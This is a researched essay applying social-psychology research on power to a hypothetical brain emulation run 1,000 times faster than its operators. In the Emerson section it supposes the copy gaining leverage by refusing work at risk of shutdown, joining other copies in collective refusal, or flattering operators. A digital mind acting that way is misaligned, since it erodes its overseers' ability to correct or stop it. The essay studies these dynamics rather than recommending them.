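# Whether a cognitive speed advantage confers psychological power

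## What psychologists mean by power, and what a fast emulated mind would be

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks and feels as that person would. Suppose a company has done this with a volunteer and runs the copy 1,000 times faster than a living brain. During an operator's eight-hour shift, the copy lives through about eleven months. It can spend an hour on a problem while the operator reaches for a cup of coffee. But it owns nothing, it cannot leave the computer, and any operator can switch it off.

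A large body of research links power over others with better moods, quicker action and less attention to what other people think, changes known as power effects. The copy is far more capable than its operators in one respect, but they have nearly all the control. It should stay much as the volunteer was if power effects come from control, but it might change if they come from being, or feeling, far more capable than everyone nearby.

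### Kinds of power

Social psychologists most often define power as asymmetric control over valued resources, a definition Tost (2015) adopts in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*. Control is asymmetric when one party controls more of what the other wants than vice versa. The resources can be money, food or a job, but also information, expertise, affection or approval. This kind of power, called social power, always requires a second person who wants something.

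Older definitions treated power as influence, the ability to get others to do things. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) explains why some researchers moved away from them. Influence depends partly on what the powerful person holds and partly on whether the other person is willing to comply, and a definition based on influence doesn't separate the two. Control over outcomes is easier to define and to set up in a laboratory.

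Personal power, by contrast, is the capacity to act as one chooses and to resist other people's influence. *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power* (Overbeck, 2010) traces the contrast to an old distinction between "power over" and "power to". For example, a hermit who grows all his own food has a lot of "power to" but no "power over" anybody. Overbeck notes that psychologists have studied personal power at length, but mostly under other names, such as competence, autonomy and self-efficacy, so it has never become part of a single psychology of power.

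Psychologists also distinguish structural power, the control a person actually has, from the sense of power, the person's belief that they can influence others or get their way. Status is the respect and esteem that others feel for a person.

Tost uses the example of two teammates, Pat and Sandy, to show that a person can have status without power. The team thinks highly of Pat, who tells Sandy to do something Sandy would rather not do. If Sandy wants Pat's approval, or the team's, Pat has something to give or withhold, and Sandy may well comply. If Sandy cares about neither, Pat has status but no power.

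To extend the example to the other terms, suppose Sandy draws up the holiday rota and Pat wants August off. Sandy now has structural power over Pat, even if nobody admires Sandy. Sandy may have this control and still have a low sense of power, perhaps from dreading the yearly complaints about the rota. If Pat has savings and another job offer, Pat has plenty of personal power regardless of the rota, because Pat can quit.

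Researchers have also found such gaps between holding power and feeling it. Tost cites a review by Bugental and Lewis of people who held structural power but felt powerless, and an experiment she ran with Johnson in which giving people actual control affected their behaviour differently from making them feel powerful. Other researchers have found that the two have the same effects, so holding power and feeling it are loosely linked.

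By these definitions, the copy in the computer has very little structural power, and its operators have a great deal of power over it. Its personal power is lopsided, since it can think about whatever it likes for as long as it likes but can't stop its operators from switching it off. Its advantage is a capability asymmetry, a large difference in what two parties can do or work out. This gives the copy social power only if it lets the copy control something the operators want. It could, because Tost lists expertise as a resource, and operators who badly need an answer that only the copy can supply depend on it to some degree. It is harder to tell from the copy's situation whether it would have a sense of power.

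### The approach-inhibition theory

Most later research on power has set out to test a theory from a 2003 paper by the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. They defined power as one person's capacity, relative to another's, to change the other's state by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of the paper, stresses how carefully they distinguished power from status, authority (which comes with an office) and dominance (their term for behaviour aimed at getting power). A person can have any of these without the others.

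The mechanism is based on earlier work on motivation, which describes two systems in the brain. The approach system responds to rewards and opportunities and gets a person to pursue them. The inhibition system interrupts what a person is doing, directs attention to threats and brings on anxiety. Keltner and colleagues reasoned that powerful people live among more rewards and meet less interference, which activates the approach system. People without power face more threats, punishments and constraints, which activate the inhibition system. From this they derived predictions in four areas.

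| Area | More power | Less power |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | More positive feeling | More negative feeling |
| Attention | Rewards, and other people as means to one's own ends | Threats, punishments and other people's interests |
| Judgement | Quick and automatic, with more reliance on stereotypes | Slower, more deliberate, often more accurate about others |
| Conduct | Disinhibited, in line with one's own traits, sometimes improper | Held back and fitted to the situation |

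Disinhibition, the best known of these, means acting on an impulse that manners or caution would normally check. *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) describes an experiment by Ward and Keltner in which people shared a limited supply of cookies. Those in the powerful position ate more, and were more likely to chew with their mouths open and get crumbs on the table. On judgement, the 2003 theory drew on a study of US Supreme Court opinions, in which justices writing for a minority reasoned with more complexity than justices writing for a unanimous court. This is weaker evidence than the cookie experiment, because a judge who has to answer a majority has more sides of the case to address, regardless of how power affects the mind.

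Keltner and colleagues also expected that having to answer to somebody for one's decisions, or facing a threat to one's position, would restrain the effects of power. Both limits would apply in full to a mind that other people can inspect and switch off.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 1,712 results from 813 separate samples with 269,534 participants, found good support for the theory overall. Support was stronger for the approach half than the inhibition half, as power was linked to attention to reward more strongly than lack of power was linked to attention to threat. Power also affected behaviour mostly through feelings and less through thinking. This fits poorly with Guinote's view, which keeps the approach system but ties it more to pursuing important goals than to pleasant mood.

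Tyler Sabey, who led the meta-analysis, compares power to caffeine in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). Power strengthens tendencies a person already has, so it is associated with more helping and speaking up in some people and with more aggression and rash decisions in others. If that is right, a powerful emulation's behavior would depend heavily on whom the company had copied.

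A second meta-analysis, Wei and Jiao (2025), *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, pooled 245 samples and separated objective power (having control) from subjective power (feeling powerful). Objective power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also had a direct effect that made them more inhibited. Subjective power explained behaviour better than objective power did. One interpretation is that control people hold without feeling it brings mainly the burdens of the position. The copy might instead feel powerful while controlling very little.

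### Making people powerful in a laboratory

Researchers studying the effects of power cannot rely on comparing bosses with their staff, because bold people may be more likely to become bosses. So they create power themselves, usually in one of two ways.

One method is to assign people a role. Galinsky and colleagues had 32 students and university staff, in groups of two or three, fill in a leadership questionnaire. The experimenter then announced that one person would manage a Lego-building task and the rest would be builders. The manager would direct the work, evaluate the builders in private and decide how to split a $15 bonus between the builders and the manager. The builders would have no say in any of this. The roles had actually been assigned at random beforehand, and the groups never did the building task.

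Before the task was due to start, everyone played one hand of computer blackjack, supposedly for another study. They held 16 against a dealer's 10, a bad position in which taking another card improves the odds, though most professional players decline to. Twelve of the 13 managers (92%) took the card, compared with 11 of the 19 builders (58%) and 10 of the 17 people in a separate group with no role (59%). So having power seems to have pushed people to act, and lacking it did not hold them back. The groups were small, however. If two of the managers who took the card had declined it, the managers' share would have fallen to 77%.

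Unlike the builders, the managers controlled other people's pay and, through the split, their own. Galinsky and colleagues concede in a footnote that the role therefore mixes social with personal power, and that they cannot tell which of the two produced the effect. The footnote doesn't mention that the experimenter also told managers their questionnaire answers made them the best suited to the job. This praise for their ability makes it harder to use the study to judge whether superior ability would be enough by itself.

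Some role experiments better separate power from the power holder's own pay. Guinote describes studies in which managers earn a fixed amount while their subordinates' pay depends on the managers' evaluations. In another study, by Fiske and Dépret, participants gave opinions on internship applicants. Some believed their opinion carried 30% of the weight in the final decision, and the others believed it carried none.

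The other usual method is to have people recall a real incident. In their second experiment, Galinsky and colleagues asked half of 66 undergraduates to write about a time when they had power over someone, defined in the instructions as controlling whether another person got something they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate them. The rest wrote about a time when someone had such power over them. Each student then went to a separate room where a fan was blowing straight at the chair, and nothing indicated whether they were allowed to touch it. Of the students who had recalled having power, 69% moved the fan, turned it off or unplugged it, compared with 42% of those who had recalled being under someone's power.

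Recall is meant to work because memory stores power together with the habits that go with it, so bringing back one brings back the other. It also rules out some other explanations for how people behave. A manager in the Lego experiment might take a card because managers are supposed to be decisive, or because planning the task left less attention for blackjack. A student who has just finished an essay has no role to live up to and no task to plan. In the fan experiment, however, the students who had recalled having power also divided some lottery tickets between themselves and another participant while the fan was blowing, so the experiment did not test memory alone. Memories of power also seldom involve only control. The researchers sorted the essays by type of relationship, and one type was teacher and student, in which the teacher evaluates the student but usually also knows more.

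Most experiments of either kind also lack a neutral group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 257 of them (64%) compared high power only with low power. A difference between those two groups could come from the effects of having power, of lacking it, or both, but more than half of the 257 studies attributed it to high power. The missing neutral group matters for the copy because the copy is under command, while a person can lack power over others without being under anyone's command.

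### Emulated minds and the speed-up factor

An emulated mind, which some authors call an upload, copies how a person's mind works as well as how the person talks. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation if it gives them by running the same internal causes. They use the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory, or find that there was none. The distinction matters for power effects because a simulation that had learned from text how powerful people talk might sound like a person who had grown bolder, but only an emulation would be running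 the human mechanism.

The speed-up factor is the number of units of time that an emulated mind experiences for each unit that passes outside:

subjective time = outside time × speed-up factor

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) gives the example of a mind running at twice human speed, which might experience two seconds for each of ours. Even a 10% advantage would give a mind more than an extra month of thinking each year. At 1,000 times human speed, it would experience 1,000 years in one of ours.

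| Time outside | Time for the emulated mind |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 1 hour | about 6 weeks |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

The same arithmetic makes everyone else seem slow to the copy. When an operator takes ten seconds to answer a question, the copy waits nearly three subjective hours.

Nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show the connections between cells is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains some 16,000 nerve cells, and people had fully checked the computer's tracing of 104 of them. Researchers have run models close to the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with much simplified cells and without a map of any actual person's connections. Zanichelli and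 colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

In the newest results, from March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form memories, because nothing in it changes with experience. A human emulation with that limitation could not get used to being powerful. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that learns to predict recordings might also be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense. The fast copy is therefore a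 thought experiment. It also assumes that an emulation would have feelings and keep the person's character, which Zanichelli and colleagues' report leaves aside.

Speed is also easy to confuse with other advantages a digital mind might have. Sotala lists it separately from better algorithms, new mental abilities and skills transferred from other minds. Even extra hardware does not always increase speed. If 1% of a computation has to run step by step, no number of processors can make the whole computation more than 100 times faster than a single processor would. Sotala suggests that the surplus hardware might instead provide something like a larger working memory, which would let a mind consider more at once. The copy has no such improvement and is only faster.

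The copy begins with the volunteer's memories, skills and blind spots, but has more time to use them, and for some purposes extra time is nearly as useful as talent. If it had a library on its disk, it could read for 2.7 years in a single outside day and end up much better informed. But it would not learn about outside events any sooner, and it could not hurry an experiment or another person's reply. Having longer to think also doesn't make a person wise, and someone with a bad idea may only become surer of it. The basic case is therefore the volunteer with the same judgement and much more time, and any knowledge or skill the copy gains from that time is an addition to that case.

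### Three views of where power effects come from

Three accounts of power's effects imply different outcomes for this copy. On the first account, power changes people through the control they have over others, so a mind without such control should show none of the effects, however fast it runs. On the second, feeling capable and independent is enough, so a mind that can outthink its operators might change even if they can still switch it off. On the third, people evolved to respond to signs of rank, so the copy would change if its speed, or the way the operators treated it, worked as a sign that it ranked above them.

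## The view that power changes people through control over others

On this view, the copy's speed matters only if it gives the copy control over something its operators want. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson worked out when an advantage amounts to control. He objected to treating power as a personal trait, because the same man may dominate one neighbour and obey another. Saying that someone has power therefore means little without saying over whom. Emerson left skills and wealth out of his theory because a skill that matters a lot in one relationship may be irrelevant in another.

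### Power as another person's dependence

Emerson's account starts with dependence. A person depends on someone else more if he badly wants what the other can give or withhold, and less if he could get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too, so a job offer across the road frees a worker from his boss more than an offer in a distant city does. Power is the same relation seen from the other side:

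A's power over B = B's dependence on A

B's power over A = A's dependence on B

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, even if A never tries. B usually has some power over A too, and Emerson called the difference between the two amounts a power advantage. If the amounts are equal, neither person has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. He compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. Both pairs may be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb had far more power over each other.

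Emerson's main example is about children. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B, so only A has someone else to play with. Emerson expected A to gradually come to dominate B, without either child necessarily understanding why. B says yes more often, A notices, and each child's view of himself changes to match.

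A is no stronger or cleverer than before C arrived, which makes this a good case for the view, but Emerson's example is hypothetical. The two experiments he reports studied people who depended on a group. They conformed more when they wanted more from the group, and less when other groups accepted them. These results support his account of who has power, but they provide little evidence about what having power does to a person.

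### The copy and the operator who keeps it running

Suppose the copy writes software, and one operator supplies its hardware and electricity. Emerson illustrated his theory with made-up scores from 1 to 5, and similar scores work here, though he gave no formula for combining how much people want something with how easily they could get it elsewhere.

In the first case, the operator has substitutes for the copy's work. The copy badly wants to keep running and can't get electricity from anyone else, so its dependence on the operator is 5. The operator wants the software, but other engineers could write it, or the operator could start a saved backup of the same volunteer. The operator's dependence on the copy is only 1. The operator therefore has a power of 5 over the copy, and the copy has a power of 1 over the operator.

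In the second case, the copy has no substitutes. A bank's payment system has failed, and the copy has spent the day rewriting it, so nobody else understands the code. A backup saved that morning is eleven months behind by evening, and the bank can't wait for it to catch up. The operator's dependence on the copy rises to 5, while the copy needs electricity as much as before.

| | Operator's power over the copy | Copy's power over the operator | Operator's advantage |
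|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has substitutes | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Operator has none | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The operator can still switch the copy off, but would then lose the payment system. The copy can refuse to work at the risk of its existence.

The copy runs at the same speed in both cases. Its speed affects the scores only by changing what the operator wants from it or could get elsewhere. In one outside hour, the copy can do 1,000 hours of work, which would take an employee on a 40-hour week about six months. That speed may be the copy's main source of power if the operator needs the work tonight, but it is a convenience if the operator can wait six months or split the job among 25 people for a week.

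Emerson also expected unequal relationships to be unstable, because the weaker side has reason to make them more equal. The copy could do this by caring less about whether it keeps running, which would weaken the operator's main threat. It can't look for another supplier because it can't leave the computer. It might join with other copies and refuse to work unless the operator treats them all better. Or it might make the operator value it more by offering praise and deference, which Emerson noted are easy to give and which many people prize. A copy in the first case might therefore become ingratiating, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually expect power to do.

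### Whether skill can be power without control

Some researchers think power does not have to involve resources. Tost cites Sturm and Antonakis, who define it as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. This definition seems to include people who get their way through ability alone. Tost replies that nobody can enforce their will without controlling something others want.

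The argument depends on the difference between influencing people and enforcing one's will. A skilled arguer can influence people, and so can someone they like or owe a favour. But if people still refuse after hearing the argument, the arguer needs something to give or withhold. Tost says the same of titles. A department head who cannot affect anyone's pay, duties or prospects has no way to make an unwilling person comply. The same is true of status, as with Pat and Sandy.

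Tost acknowledges that weaker people sometimes win, and argues that they do so by changing who holds the resources or how much those resources are worth. Workers who go on strike, for example, are no more skilled than they were the day before, but they are now withholding their labor.

On this view, the copy would not have power just because it could outargue every operator. It could spend three subjective months preparing for a two-hour meeting, answer every objection, and still lose because the operator didn't feel like agreeing.

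One could reply that Tost herself counts expertise as a resource, so a mind that knows far more than its operators already controls something valuable. The view would then make much the same predictions as its rivals, because being much more capable than other people would nearly always count as control.

Emerson's account distinguishes expertise from power. Expertise gives power over people who want it and can't easily get it elsewhere, but only if the expert can withhold it. The copy might not be able to withhold its expertise if operators could read its working notes, or restart it from a save each time it refused until it answered. The view therefore predicts a difference between two equally capable copies if only one can refuse to hand over its answers. Power should change that copy and not the other.

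This defence makes the view hard to test. Human experts can nearly always withhold what they know, at least by being slow or unhelpful, so few human cases will separate ability from control. Tost's list of resources is also so long that nearly everyone controls something on it. If a powerless but brilliant person began to act like a boss, a defender of the view could always find somebody whose approval that person controlled. The view is only worth testing if its defenders say beforehand which resources count.

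### Kipnis's supervisors

Emerson and Tost explain who has power, while the psychologist David Kipnis studied what power does to the person who has it. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), he had 28 business students each supervise workers from a distance in a simulated job. Half of the students could, for example, give raises, dock pay or transfer workers. The other half had none of these powers and had to rely on talking.

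MacLellan (2013) summarises the results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. The supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and only 32 of these (16%) relied on persuasion. Supervisors without powers used persuasion every time, which isn't surprising because they had no other means. The 16% is more interesting because the supervisors with powers were just as free to persuade but mostly used other methods.

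Afterwards, the supervisors rated their workers' ability and value to the company, and said whether they would rehire them or recommend them for promotion. Supervisors with powers gave significantly lower ratings. Among these supervisors, those who had tried to influence their workers most often also had the lowest opinion of them. Either could have caused the other, because a supervisor who thinks a worker is no good has more reason to keep intervening.

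Kipnis also asked the supervisors whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke. 35% of those with powers said yes, compared with 79% of those without. Each group had 14 people, so these percentages represent about 5 and 11 supervisors.

Supervisors without powers were also almost three times as likely as those with powers to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, while those with powers more often attributed it to something external, such as pay. The two groups did not differ in self-esteem, although later research has linked power to higher self-esteem. The lack of a difference is puzzling if power works by making people feel better about themselves, because the supervisors with powers came to think less of their workers without coming to think more of themselves.

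The experiment fits the control view well, since an experimenter gave some students control and their opinion of other people fell. But it does not completely isolate control over others, because supervisors with powers also had more ways of getting the job done and may have felt freer as well as more in charge. The experiment also had only 28 participants, all business students.

### An attempt to repeat the experiment

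MacLellan searched for a direct replication of the study and asked several leading researchers whether they knew of a published one. None did, so he attempted one himself for an undergraduate thesis.

MacLellan emailed whole degree programmes at two universities and recruited seven participants, four studying business and three studying international development. Each supervised two workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles in another room, but the workers did not exist and MacLellan had set their output beforehand. Four participants could offer a $2 raise, threaten a $2 deduction or fire a worker, while the other three could only try to persuade the workers.

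By MacLellan's count, participants in the group with powers used them in one of 12 attempts at leadership, compared with 84% in Kipnis's study. MacLellan found no clear difference in how the two groups rated their workers, and suggested that norms about managing people had probably changed over 40 years.

His count doesn't support that, because it included only threats of punishment. The thesis also reports that all four participants with powers offered their workers a raise for doing better. Kipnis had counted raises as a use of power, so by his method the 2013 figure would have been much higher than one in 12. The study had other problems too. Three of the seven participants openly questioned whether the workers were real. Participants got the same $10 gift card however well the workers did, so they had little reason to care about the workers' performance. With three or four people in a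 group, even a large effect of power on the ratings would have been easy to miss. For these reasons, the attempt provides very little evidence about whether Kipnis was right.

### How forceful tactics change the person who uses them

Kipnis later set out an explanation for these changes in a chapter of *The Use and Abuse of Power*, edited by Lee-Chai and Bargh. He called the changes in the person doing the influencing "metamorphic effects". They begin when someone uses a forceful tactic, such as an order or a threat, and it works. The user concludes that the tactic caused the other person's behaviour, and so gives them little credit even for good work, because it seems to come from pressure rather than their own ability or effort. The user then thinks less of them, avoids their company and may stop applying ordinary moral standards to them. Kipnis thought this made exploitation more likely.

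A manager who orders a report and gets an excellent one may credit their own firmness. If they had instead explained why the report mattered and left the decision to the employee, they would credit the employee.

So Kipnis did not think influencing people was harmful in itself. People who succeed by explaining their reasons, or even by begging, believe the other person decided to agree. If the copy only ever persuades its operators, it should go on seeing them as people who make up their own minds. It would have few other tactics available anyway. In a 1980 study by Kipnis and two colleagues, which MacLellan cites, people used reasoned arguments most with their superiors, less with their co-workers, and least with their subordinates.

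The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In field studies, Kipnis found that as machines took over the skilled parts of a job, managers blamed poor work more on laziness and less on lack of ability. Managers also said that workers in these routine jobs avoided responsibility and took little pride in their work. Kipnis admitted that these descriptions might be accurate, because firms may hire less motivated people for unskilled work.

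Kipnis then turned to experiments. In the first, with O'Neal and Craig, students learned one of three ways to persuade somebody to join a campaign for changes to the curriculum. Some gave reasons, some asked for a small favour first, and some asked for a very large favour, let the person refuse, and then made the real request. The other person always agreed in the end. Kipnis had expected the students who used tricks to see their targets as submissive. Instead, they saw their targets as more dominant than the students who gave reasons saw theirs. The researchers attributed this to people thinking of such tricks as something the weak use on the strong. That is plausible, but they proposed it after the prediction had failed.

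The second experiment in *Changes in Self-Perceptions as a Result of Successfully Persuading Others* (Rind and Kipnis, 1999) again used reasoned arguments and the trick with the large favour, and added a group that simply demanded agreement. The target was an actor who always gave in. Students who had used reasons described themselves as intelligent and friendly, those who had made demands as dominant and unfriendly, and those who had used the trick as submissive.

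This result is hard to explain on the control view. The students who made demands had no obvious reward to offer or punishment to threaten, but they still felt dominant afterward. They had told someone what to do and seen it done. If that experience is enough to change people, then control over resources matters mainly because it makes forceful tactics available and effective. Someone who got the same experience in another way might change in the same way.

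A fast mind that persuades too well might come to believe that it controls people. Suppose the copy spends subjective months preparing for each conversation, knows every operator's objections in advance, and persuades them each time. It may conclude that the operators had no real choice, even though it only gave them reasons. Kipnis also counted one-sided arguments and selective information among the controlling techniques, and a mind with plenty of time could become very good at both. Persuasion would protect the copy from metamorphic effects only while it believed that its operators could say no.

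Overbeck and Park (2001) suggest treating influence and control as a continuum, with influence at the weak end. A very persuasive copy would then be partway toward control. Tost's account distinguishes the two more sharply, because an operator who can refuse without losing anything is free, however good the copy's argument was.

### Why people with control may pay less attention

Another explanation is that power reduces the attention people pay to others. Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, argued that people pay close attention to anyone who controls what happens to them. An employee whose boss decides on promotions has good reason to learn what puts the boss in a bad mood, while the boss has less reason to study the employee. Fiske added that powerful people often have too many people and decisions to keep track of, and that those with a strong need for dominance may not want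 to pay attention. Powerful people then rely on stereotypes, which Fiske thought also helped to keep them in power, because a stereotype is itself a way of controlling people.

A fast copy under command, by contrast, needs to understand its operators, because they decide whether it runs and what it does. It is also unlikely to be short of time to think about what they say. Unless the volunteer had a strong need to dominate, none of Fiske's reasons for inattention would apply, so the copy should form a detailed picture of each operator.

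The operators are more likely than the copy to be inattentive. They control it, and in one shift it can produce more than they could read in months. They may well settle for a rough idea of what "the emulation" is like.

Later experiments have not all supported Fiske. In one by Overbeck and Park, which MacLellan describes, participants played either professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting. The professors, who had more power, remembered more details of the exchange than the students did. This may be because people in charge feel more responsible for getting things right. Bosses may also seem inattentive simply because each has many subordinates, while each subordinate has one boss.

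*Power boosts reliance on preferred processing styles* calls earlier findings on power and stereotyping contradictory. It proposes that power strengthens a person's existing way of thinking, much as Sabey's comparison with caffeine suggests. Control over others would then make some people rely on stereotypes more and others less.

### Evidence that separates control over others from control over oneself

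High positions usually bring both power over other people and more control over one's own life. In *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018) examined which of the two is associated with bad behaviour. They asked 793 people in Poland how much power they had over others, how much control they had over their own lives, and how prone they were to verbal aggression.

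People with more power over others reported slightly more aggression, with a correlation of 0.18. Control over one's own life had almost no correlation with aggression (0.01). But people who have one kind of control tend to have the other, so each can hide the other's effect. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, power over others predicted more aggression and personal control predicted less. A second survey, of 445 people, showed the same pattern for willingness to exploit others, and a third, of 557 employees at different levels of seniority, showed it for both aggression and willingness to exploit.

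This is some of the better evidence for the control view because it separates two things that most experiments mix, but it is still weak. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the differences in aggression between people, and participants reported their own behaviour. Aggressive people may also seek power over others, a problem that *Interpersonal Power* (2013) finds in much of the field research on corruption.

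A later online study, *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*, also found a difference. Only social power affected how competent participants thought other people were. But the powerful participants rated rich people and the powerless ones rated poor people, so the groups were not judging the same people.

### What the view predicts for a fast mind that controls nothing

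If the view is right, a copy that controls nothing its operators want should show no power effects, whether it runs at 1,000 or a million times human speed. It should behave like other people in a weak position, watching its operators closely, choosing its words carefully and giving reasons instead of orders. A copy that runs at ordinary speed but controls the staff's pay should change more than the fast one.

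On this view, the fast copy should begin to change once its operators depend on it and it can refuse them. Even then, the change might be slow in the copy's subjective time. In Emerson's example, A learns of his power by hearing B say yes repeatedly. An operator who agreed to ten requests in a shift would give the copy about one yes per subjective month.

A copy that became pushy or began to stereotype its operators would not necessarily disprove the view. Cislak and colleagues cite experiments in which people with little control over their own lives showed more approach behaviour and more stereotyping, much as powerful people do. The copy, whose operators can switch it off at any moment, might behave this way because it has so little control over its own life. The company could test this by guaranteeing the copy's electricity without giving it control over anybody else. If the pushiness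 came from this lack of control, it should then fade.

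## The view that feeling capable and independent is enough

Control over other people can hardly affect someone who has seen no sign of it. If a company promotes an employee but forgets to tell her, she will behave as she did before. This suggests that the psychological effects of power come from a state of mind, and that commanding others is just the usual way to produce it. If great ability can produce the same state, a copy that outthinks everyone it deals with could show these effects without ever having a subordinate.

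There is decent evidence that a state of mind matters. In the fan experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, the students who recalled having power controlled nobody at the time. In Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis, feeling powerful explained behaviour better than having control did.

Imagining a position of power can be enough to make people feel powerful. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) asked some people to imagine living in a large apartment and choosing a flatmate from several applicants, and others to imagine urgently needing a room. In a pilot study with 57 people, those who imagined choosing felt much more powerful. In the main research, imagined power made people overconfident about what they knew.

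It is harder to tell whether ability can produce this state. The participants all remembered or imagined having control over somebody, so the experiments show only that they didn't need to have control at that moment.

### The Personal Sense of Power scale

Researchers often measure the feeling of power with the Personal Sense of Power scale, which Cameron Anderson, Oliver John and Dacher Keltner presented in 2012. People rate its eight statements, reprinted in *It's All About Power* (Körner, Heydasch and Schütz, 2022), from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Half describe having influence, such as "I can get them to do what I want" and "If I want to, I get to make the decisions". The other half describe lacking it, such as "My ideas and opinions are often ignored", so researchers reverse those ratings.

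The statements can be about one person, a group or people in general. Anderson, John and Keltner found that a person's scores in different relationships were only moderately related, so the copy might feel powerful with one operator but not with another.

Körner and two colleagues gave a German version to 573 adults. On average, people agreed that they could get others to listen (5.55 out of 7), but not that they had a great deal of power (3.57). High scorers tended to have more self-esteem and more positive feelings, and to be less sensitive to criticism and threats. Approach-inhibition theory predicts this pattern for powerful people, but it could also arise because cheerful, confident people find it easier to influence others.

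The scale measures how influential people feel. Despite its name, it doesn't measure personal power in the sense of freedom from other people, and it doesn't measure ability. A copy that had solved every problem anyone gave it would still score low if its operators ignored its opinions and made all the decisions. So the finding that people with a high sense of power act boldly applies to people who feel influential, and someone can feel very capable without feeling influential.

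However, feeling influential and having control do not always go together. Tost notes that some people are inclined to feel powerful wherever they stand in a hierarchy. Körner and colleagues (2022) give the example of an employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation without formal authority. The copy could end up in the same position if its operators got used to following its advice.

Such cases may be exceptions. Körner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control and the feeling of power are typically highly correlated. *The Source of Power Matters* (2022) also reports that actual position was a better predictor than felt power of how men in a military setting perceived sexual interest. But the comparison was a little unfair to felt power. The four positively worded statements used to measure it fitted together poorly, so the researchers kept only one of the eight statements, about having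 a great deal of power.

### Power as freedom from other people

The copy may feel free even if it doesn't feel influential. *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, 2009) is the best-known study of whether freedom changes people as influence does. It compared power over others with freedom from others in an experiment with 113 people and a large field study. The researchers reported that freedom increased stereotyping and power over others reduced it, but that both had similar effects on behavioural approach, the readiness to go after what one wants. This would be good evidence for the view, because it suggests that people can become bolder without controlling anybody.

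The third author was Diederik Stapel, whose university suspended him in 2011 for inventing data. Journals have since retracted dozens of his papers, but the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, lists this one without a retraction notice. That doesn't show that the data are sound, so a replication by other researchers is better evidence than the original study.

*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people. Social power again led to less stereotyping than personal power, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in the original study. The effects on approach did not replicate.

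*Social and Personal Power* (2019), an invited reply from the original researchers, argues that these results largely support the 2009 paper. It attributes the weak results on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and the missing effect on approach to a change in the instructions. It also notes that the two kinds of power again produced similar levels of approach, but this would also have happened if neither had any effect. The results therefore provide little evidence that freedom by itself makes people bolder.

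*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies, conducted in Europe, the United States and India, on why people want power. The studies found that gaining autonomy, or freedom from other people's control, satisfied people's desire for power, while gaining influence over others did not. For example, a middle manager may want a promotion mainly so that nobody can cancel her holiday.

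If that is right, a copy that felt free might lose interest in controlling its operators. But these studies are about what people want from power. Even if the manager gets her holiday, having forty people report to her might change her.

Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, examined whether feeling free makes people feel influential, and vice versa. They combined a new experiment on 298 people with data on 498 people from Lammers's earlier research. In the new experiment, four groups spent seven minutes describing a time when they had control over others, had no control over others, were free from others' control or were under it. A fifth group described their last trip to buy groceries. Everyone then rated how much control they had in that situation over other people and over what happened to themselves.

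People who recalled being free from others' control did not report significantly more influence than people who recalled buying groceries, but the estimate was very imprecise, so a large difference is still possible. People who recalled being under someone's control felt less influential than those who recalled buying groceries. People who recalled having power over others did not feel freer than the grocery group, which the researchers suggest may be because leaders have responsibilities and face scrutiny.

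Leach and colleagues concluded that people need to feel a certain amount of autonomy before they can feel influential, but that beyond this point the two feelings vary independently. On this account, freedom makes people feel less powerless but doesn't make them feel they have power over anyone.

### Two feelings of power with different effects

The most detailed evidence that these feelings differ comes from Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*. They collected twelve samples with 2,878 people in total, most of whom they recruited online in the United States. They started with 20 draft statements and kept ten, five for each kind of power. These are some of them:

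| Personal power | Social power |
|---|---|
| Others have little to no say regarding what I do | I dictate what others do |
| I can ignore others when I make my decisions | People take orders from me |
| I have full control over what I do | I can make others do things that they would not do otherwise |

People agreed much more with the statements about personal power. The average rating was 5.36 out of 7 for having full control over what they do, but 2.70 for dictating what others do.

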